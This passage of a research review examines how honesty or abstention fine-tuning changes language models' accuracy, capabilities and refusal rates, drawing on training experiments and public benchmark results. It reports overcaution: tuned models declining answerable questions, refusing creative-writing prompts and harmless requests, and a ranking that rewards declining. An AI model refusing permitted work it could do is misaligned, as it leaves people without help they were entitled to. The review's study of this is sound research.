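Without a tool, the model must either answer from memory or abstain, and in the TruthRL experiments Llama abstained more often without documents than with them. Developers who train a model to rely on search should also test it with search turned off, because the training can stop the model from saying "I don't know", which it still needs to do when it can't search.

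## Effects on attempted answers and on general capabilities

After honesty fine-tuning, a model usually gets a larger share of its attempted answers right. This may be because it declines more of the hard questions, or because it answers the same questions more accurately. The training can also change abilities that have little to do with abstention, such as arithmetic or following instructions. Many studies combine these effects in a single before-and-after comparison, but each needs its own test.

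| Effect | Test |
|---|---|
| Selection: the model attempts easier questions | Compare the untuned and tuned models on only the questions that the tuned one attempts |
| Changed answers to the same questions | Make both models answer every question and compare their forced accuracy |
| Changes in unrelated abilities | Run standard benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics and following instructions |

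### How selection raises attempted accuracy

Suppose a model gets 90% of 50 easy questions right and 30% of 50 hard ones. Training then leads it to decline 40 of the hard questions and changes nothing else.

| | Attempted | Correct | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, all questions | 100 | 45 + 15 = 60 | 60% |
| After training | 60 | 45 + 3 = 48 | 80% |
| Before training, on the same 60 questions | 60 | 45 + 3 = 48 | 80% |

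Attempted accuracy rises by 20 points, but no answer has improved. The untrained model does just as well on the matched questions (last row).

In practice, higher accuracy on attempted questions often reflects both better answers and selection of which questions to answer. In the original R-Tuning experiment, the tuned model's accuracy on the questions it attempted was 48 points higher than the untuned model's accuracy on all questions. On matched questions the gap was 14 points, so the other 34 came from selection.

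Comparing the models on matched questions can make the tuned model look better than it is, though, because the comparison excludes questions it declines. If training makes it forget an answer and it then declines the question, the loss isn't counted. Forced accuracy includes those questions too.

### Ordinary fine-tuning can also lose correct answers

A model can lose correct answers even when its training data contain no refusals. To control for this in their tests of CRaFT, their method for selecting training examples, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on randomly chosen questions with their reference answers. The table compares this control with the basic recipe, which replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" wherever the untuned model failed.

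| Llama 3 8B, correct / wrong / declined (%) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, plain prompt | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0.0 | 40.3 / 59.7 / 0.0 | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0.1 |
| Untuned, prompt allows "I don't know" | 53.9 / 20.8 / 25.3 | 31.1 / 38.6 / 30.3 | 50.0 / 17.0 / 33.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.0 / 38.1 / 6.9 | 21.0 / 48.5 / 30.5 | 69.5 / 30.5 / 0.0 |
| Basic recipe | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 17.2 / 25.6 / 57.2 | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 |

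On TriviaQA, correct answers fell by 21.4 points after the basic recipe and by 11.8 points after ordinary fine-tuning. About half of the basic recipe's drop may therefore not be due to over-abstention.

This estimate is less certain because the researchers trained the control on a plain prompt but tested it with one that included an instruction to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The control declined 6.9% of the questions, and it might have got some of those right. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore damaged between 4.9 points' worth of answers, if the control would have got all of those questions right, and the full 11.8 points, if it would have got none right. Changed answers would then explain between 23% and 55% of the basic recipe's drop, assuming both kinds of training did the same damage.

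The refusals may not have caused the difference in results, because the control and the basic recipe also trained on different answers. The control used 10,000 reference answers, including answers to questions the model had failed. At the stated ratio of one answer to four refusals, the basic recipe used only 2,000 answers, all to questions the model could already answer.

A similar control by Yang and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, using either reference answers or refusals as the targets for questions the model did not know. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 73.7% to 71.5% with reference answers and to 71.3% with refusals. On 1,000 easy questions that the untuned model had written and answered correctly, accuracy fell to 87.7% with reference answers but only to 95.9% with refusals.

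Yang and colleagues suspect that training a model to state facts it does not know teaches it to make things up. If so, the CRaFT control overstates how much the basic recipe damages answers, and over-abstention explains more of the drop than the control suggests.

On Natural Questions, with the same prompt, which allowed "I don't know", the untuned model and the control declined almost the same share of questions, but the share the control answered correctly was 10 points lower. More abstention can't explain that gap, so either the control's answers had become worse or it was worse at choosing which questions to decline.

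On MMLU, unlike on TriviaQA, comparing against the control makes the estimated loss larger. Ordinary fine-tuning raised correct answers to 69.5%, so the basic recipe's loss is 5.6 points against the control but only 2.9 against the untuned model. A before-and-after comparison can therefore understate over-abstention as well as overstate it. The training method may explain part of the difference between the two datasets, since the researchers updated all of the model's parameters for TriviaQA but only a small added set for MMLU.

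### Forced accuracy after reinforcement learning

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues made their tuned models answer the questions the models had declined. He and colleagues did something close to this with RLEC, which trains a model to follow a confidence target in the prompt. They set the target to zero, so errors carried no penalty, and counted any remaining abstention as wrong. Their comparison model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers.

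| Forced accuracy (%) | 4B, ordinary | 4B, RLEC | 30B, ordinary | 30B, RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions pooled | 58.18 | 57.40 | 63.97 | 64.14 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.33 | 92.15 | 95.07 | 94.77 |
| MATH-500 | 69.70 | 70.50 | 77.10 | 78.60 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 20.83 | 19.79 | 26.88 | 27.29 |
| HotpotQA | 69.50 | 67.60 | 68.90 | 66.60 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 5.20 | 4.75 | 9.40 | 8.30 |
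| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 35.91 | 36.24 | 46.53 | 47.09 |

The pooled scores differ by less than a point at both sizes, so RLEC seems to have largely preserved the models' ability to answer. The biggest drop at both sizes was on HotpotQA, where some training questions had missing evidence. If the models still abstained on a few of those questions at a target of zero, that would lower the score.

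Small differences on one benchmark mean little here, because the researchers trained each version only once. Changing one normalisation step in ordinary reinforcement learning moved the MATH-500 score by 2.6 points but barely changed the pooled score.

A small loss at 4B is still plausible. He et al. trained six 4B versions with different reward settings or schedules. The five that learned to follow the confidence target had pooled forced accuracies of 56.6% to 57.4%, all below the ordinary model's 58.2%. The sixth, which did not learn to follow it, scored 58.3%. This suggests that learning adjustable abstention lowered the small model's accuracy by about one point. At 30B, both RLEC models scored slightly above the ordinary model, although one had the advantage of a higher limit on response length.

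### Coding, mathematics and instructions

Becker and colleagues ran four standard benchmarks on Qwen3-4B after ordinary fine-tuning and after Recall Rewrite, which removes claims from the training responses if the model can't recall them consistently.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.6 | 81.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 57.5 | 54.3 |
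| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 54.4 | 55.5 |
| Average | 69.8 | 68.9 |

The average fell by less than a point, and other ways of preparing the same data produced averages between 67.7 and 69.4. The researchers read the responses behind the two largest drops and found different causes. The GSM8K errors were ordinary reasoning mistakes, and none were refusals, so they probably reflect variation between training runs.

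On IFEval, the honesty-tuned model declined 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. On the other 511, both it and the ordinary model followed the instructions about 56% of the time. These figures imply that the ordinary model had followed the instructions in roughly 22 of the 30 declined prompts. Over-abstention had spread to tasks such as writing a story, which may not require knowing any facts.

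The coding result is weaker evidence than it looks because HumanEval+ was scored by whether any of ten attempts at a problem passed the tests. A model that declined half the time but otherwise always solved the problem would still pass 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰). The model could have learned to decline coding requests, since some of the mistaken refusals in the Recall Rewrite training data had replaced computer code. A score based on one attempt would be more likely to reveal this.

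Yang and colleagues tested a broader range of requests. They collected 1,320 prompts in 55 categories, including summaries, emails, advice, role-play and code, and had two language models rate the responses from 1 to 10.

| Average rating of Llama 2 13B | Untuned | Confidence-Verb | Multisample |
|---|---|---|---|
| By GPT-4 | 8.62 | 8.61 | 8.56 |
| By Auto-J | 5.56 | 5.54 | 5.52 |

The largest fall in GPT-4's ratings was 0.06 points. If each needless refusal scored 1 and the other ratings stayed the same, about 10 refusals would produce that fall, so the tuned models probably declined few of these requests. However, the prompts lacked the instruction used for factual questions, which lets the model say it can't answer. Developers who keep that instruction in every prompt might see more refusals.

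### The order of safety and abstention training

Son and colleagues found much larger losses when they combined abstention training with safety training. They used CRaFT for abstention training. For safety training, they used FalseReject, a dataset meant to teach models to refuse unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones. The last row for each model in the table gives refusals of harmless prompts from XSTest, a test for excessive safety refusals.

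| Score (%) | Untuned | Abstention only | Safety, then abstention | Abstention, then safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B**: MMLU | 62.9 | 65.5 | 46.6 | 61.8 |
| GSM8K | 65.5 | 42.3 | 35.3 | 66.6 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 26.4 | 59.6 | 74.8 | 15.2 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B**: MMLU | 69.0 | 70.8 | 61.5 | 70.5 |
| GSM8K | 62.6 | 37.5 | 60.2 | 70.1 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 35.3 | 54.8 | 65.8 | 18.2 |
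| **Gemma 2 9B**: MMLU | 71.2 | 65.2 | 60.3 | 69.6 |
| GSM8K | 47.6 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 51.8 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 82.8 | 68.6 | 84.2 | 32.4 |

Training for abstention first gave better results on every measure in the table. The models also gave more correct answers on TriviaQA: 57.5% versus 42.2% for Llama, 44.8% versus 41.1% for Qwen, and 67.5% versus 43.6% for Gemma. Qwen and Gemma gave fewer wrong answers as well, so the difference was not only in how willing the models were to answer.

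Son and colleagues suggest that safety training makes a model generally reluctant to respond, and that abstention training then adds to that reluctance. Another possible reason is that FalseReject teaches models to answer harmless requests, so using it last could undo some of the needless refusals that abstention training caused. The refusals of harmless prompts fit this explanation, since they were high whenever abstention training came last. Mixing the two datasets in one run also kept these refusals fairly low, at 16% to 36%, but all three models gave fewer correct TriviaQA answers than when trained on the datasets in either order.

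After abstention training alone, Llama and Qwen lost 23 and 25 points on GSM8K while their MMLU scores rose slightly, so testing on one benchmark isn't enough. MMLU is a poor test of unrelated abilities here because CRaFT was designed around MMLU and TriviaQA questions.

Both models' accuracy on GSM8K recovered after safety training, which is unlikely to have retaught them arithmetic. The abstention training had more likely suppressed their answers or written reasoning than erased the skill. R-Tuning likewise led Llama to decline most GSM8K problems in the TruthRL experiments. Son and colleagues report only accuracy for GSM8K, so their results don't separate declined problems from wrong answers.

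### How far claims of no cost can go

Yang and colleagues describe the loss of general helpfulness from honesty training as small, and He and colleagues report that RLEC largely preserves general capabilities. These claims fit the tests the two groups ran, but the evidence across these five studies is uneven.

- **Coding:** There is one benchmark, on one 4-billion-parameter model, and 120 of the prompts in Yang and colleagues' helpfulness test. The main results of that test do not give a separate score for code.
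- **Reasoning:** Three of the studies used GSM8K, and He and colleagues added harder problems in mathematics and science. The results range from almost no change under RLEC to a loss of 25 points under CRaFT, so a result for one training method can't support a claim about another.
- **Open conversation:** The helpfulness test covers advice, role-play and casual chat, but only with single requests. None of the five studies tested whether a model becomes more reluctant over a long exchange, for example after it has already declined once.

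A small loss also may not show up clearly in a benchmark score. With 541 prompts, a score near 57% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The 3.2-point drop on IFEval falls within that margin, yet it came from 30 identifiable refusals. Before claiming that abstention training causes no loss, researchers should therefore count the refusals on each capability benchmark and check whether the model could have done those tasks.

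## What tests of released models show

The training experiments mostly used small open models, and the researchers knew exactly how they had trained them. Most people use models from companies that publish little about their training, so outsiders can only test how those models respond.

### How AA-Omniscience tests abstention

The most regularly updated record is AA-Omniscience, the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. One question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

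Jackson and colleagues gave the models no search engine or other tools. They instructed each model to be clear when it didn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The results therefore show how models behave when the user has asked for caution.

The grading is strict about hedged guesses. In one of the grader's examples, a model doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, but suggests it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The response counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct. A model that shares its best guess with a suitable warning can therefore look as if it abstained.

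Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, released version 1.1 in October 2026. This version has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so the two sets of scores can't be compared.

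### Knowing more or guessing less

The next table shows two results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as of November 1, 2026. The net score, formerly called the Omniscience Index, is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis publishes the net score for both models, the accuracy for Fable 5.1, and a hallucination rate of 11% for Carbon. The other shares follow from these figures and are approximate because of rounding.

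| Version 1.1 | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

On November 1, Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, but Carbon had the highest net score. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave about 9 fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 and about 17 fewer wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

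Google's Gemini 4 Argon was even more cautious. On November 1 it had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. It was not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can't have been above about 49%. It must have declined or only partly answered at least about half of the questions.

### What has improved since November 2025

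The original version of the test stayed in use until October 2026, so its results can show how models improved after the launch, when the best score was 4.8. The table combines launch results with later ones from Artificial Analysis. As before, some of the shares are calculated from published scores.

| Original version | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
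| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |

Most of the improvement from Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1 came from greater knowledge. The index rose by about 39 points, 31 from more correct answers and 7 or 8 from fewer wrong ones. The share of questions left unanswered or partly answered fell from a third to less than a tenth.

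Gemini 3 Pro also took the lead by answering more questions correctly than its predecessor. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so it was no more likely to abstain when it lacked the correct answer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest case of a model improving by declining to answer more often. Artificial Analysis measured its accuracy at 55%, one percentage point below Gemini 3 Pro's, but it gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, and its score on Artificial Analysis's index was twice as high. Few of the fine-tuning experiments avoided so many errors while losing so few correct answers.

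That comparison may understate over-abstention. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had learned more than its predecessor and could have answered 60% of the questions correctly, its abstentions would have lost five correct answers per 100 questions, not one.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and that its accuracy was 1.8 points higher than Fable 5's. The published hallucination rates imply that it also gave 1.8 points more wrong answers, so the index stayed the same. If the two models know the same facts, Fable 5 was slightly more cautious, declining or only partly answering questions that Fable 5.1 gets right about half the time. This benchmark gives answering and abstaining the same expected score at that accuracy.

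*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. These rates imply that Sol declined or partly answered fewer than 8% of all questions. Since Astra's index at this setting was no higher than about 43, it must have declined or partly answered at least 18%.

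Artificial Analysis notes that Astra's improvement did not reduce its accuracy, but a model can be more accurate and still abstain too often. If Astra would have got a quarter of the unanswered questions right, it withheld 4 or 5 correct answers per 100 questions.

### How a very small model can lead a ranking

MiniCPM5-1B, a billion-parameter model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original version of the test in September 2026, at 1%. The next-lowest rate was 12%. According to Artificial Analysis, none of the three models with the lowest hallucination rates was among the top three for accuracy or for the index.

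A model can achieve such a rate by declining nearly every question. Suppose a model answers 3% of the questions correctly, gives wrong answers to 1% of the rest, and declines the others. It would have a hallucination rate of 1% and an index of about 2, which would have beaten 33 of the 36 models at the launch, even though it would be useless to almost anyone who asked it a question.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a milder version of this problem. Its hallucination rate of 26% was the lowest at the launch, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. About 22% of its responses were wrong, so its index was about −6, below the 0 it would have scored by declining every question.

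Hallucination rates also affect Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. With these weights, answering a question it now declines would raise Gemini 4 Carbon's expected score only if the model's chance of being right was above about 58%.

Fable 5.1's score would barely rise if it replaced an abstention with an answer that was certain to be correct. Its accuracy would rise, but so would its hallucination rate, because the same number of wrong answers would be divided by fewer failed questions. A developer trying to climb this ranking therefore has little reason to recover correct answers that such a model withholds.

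### Different tests, different amounts of caution

On SimpleQA Verified, the revised set of short factual questions, some models also answered nearly everything while others often abstained. But a model's behaviour on one test poorly predicts how often it will abstain on another. In Epoch AI's earlier runs of SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2% of the questions, compared with the 23% it declined or partly answered on AA-Omniscience. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was instead higher on SimpleQA Verified (82%) than on AA-Omniscience (about 62%).

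Haiku was the more cautious model on both tests, but the gap between the models was about 80 points on one and 40 on the other. The tests used different questions and different instructions, so these results can't show how much each affected the gap. Developers need to test a model with their own prompt to learn how often it will abstain in their product.

Epoch AI's newer runs can't update this comparison, because their prompt tells models to guess.

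AbstentionBench mostly tests a different kind of abstention, on questions that no model could answer, for example because necessary information is missing. In the original 2025 tests, training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average. This may be because such training usually rewards reaching an answer, so a model learns to fill in missing information instead of pointing out the gap.

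Reasoning models can abstain, despite the 2025 result. Gemini 4 Carbon declined or partly answered more than a third of the AA-Omniscience questions even at high effort. However, a model can be good at declining obscure factual questions and still fail to notice that a question has no answer, so neither benchmark can replace the other.

### What developers report

Developers' published hallucination rates can be hard to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Early copies gave a rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 that afternoon the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and OpenAI later changed them again. The company told Fortune it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance".

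The revision made the improvement look larger. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the first version and about a fifth in the second. Both sets of figures are far below the 51% and 92% that Artificial Analysis measured for the same models. The two organisations must be measuring different things, since Artificial Analysis's benchmark uses deliberately hard questions and divides wrong answers only by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

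OpenAI and Artificial Analysis agree that Astra makes fewer errors than Sol, but OpenAI's rates alone don't show how much of the improvement came from declining more questions.

Some released products also combine several models, so it is harder to tell which model a test has measured. Anthropic's servers flag some requests as a safety risk and redirect them to another Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 responded to 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions. Those responses count towards Fable 5's score, so a safety measure can change a model's apparent willingness to admit ignorance.

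### Why these scores can't reveal over-abstention

A public score can show that a model declined a question, but not whether it would have answered correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon declined or partly answered about 37% of the questions in version 1.1. If it had been forced to answer those questions, its accuracy would have risen from 59% to about 62% if it got a tenth of them right, or to about 77% if it got half right.

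Fable 5.1 answered about 9 more questions per 100 correctly than Carbon. That difference may only reflect facts that Fable 5.1 learned and Carbon didn't, so it doesn't show whether Carbon abstains too often.

Testing the same model with two prompts, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, would give a much better estimate. Artificial Analysis could do this by running AA-Omniscience a second time with an instruction to guess. The company already has the questions and grading system, so the main expense would be another set of responses from each model.

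Even with those figures, nobody outside the companies could say how much of the over-abstention came from honesty fine-tuning, because developers rarely disclose which training made a released model more or less willing to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro may decline more than Gemini 3 Pro because Google rewarded abstention, added refusals to its training data or changed something unrelated that made the model more cautious. Separating these explanations would require Google to publish results for versions of the model that differ only in abstention training.
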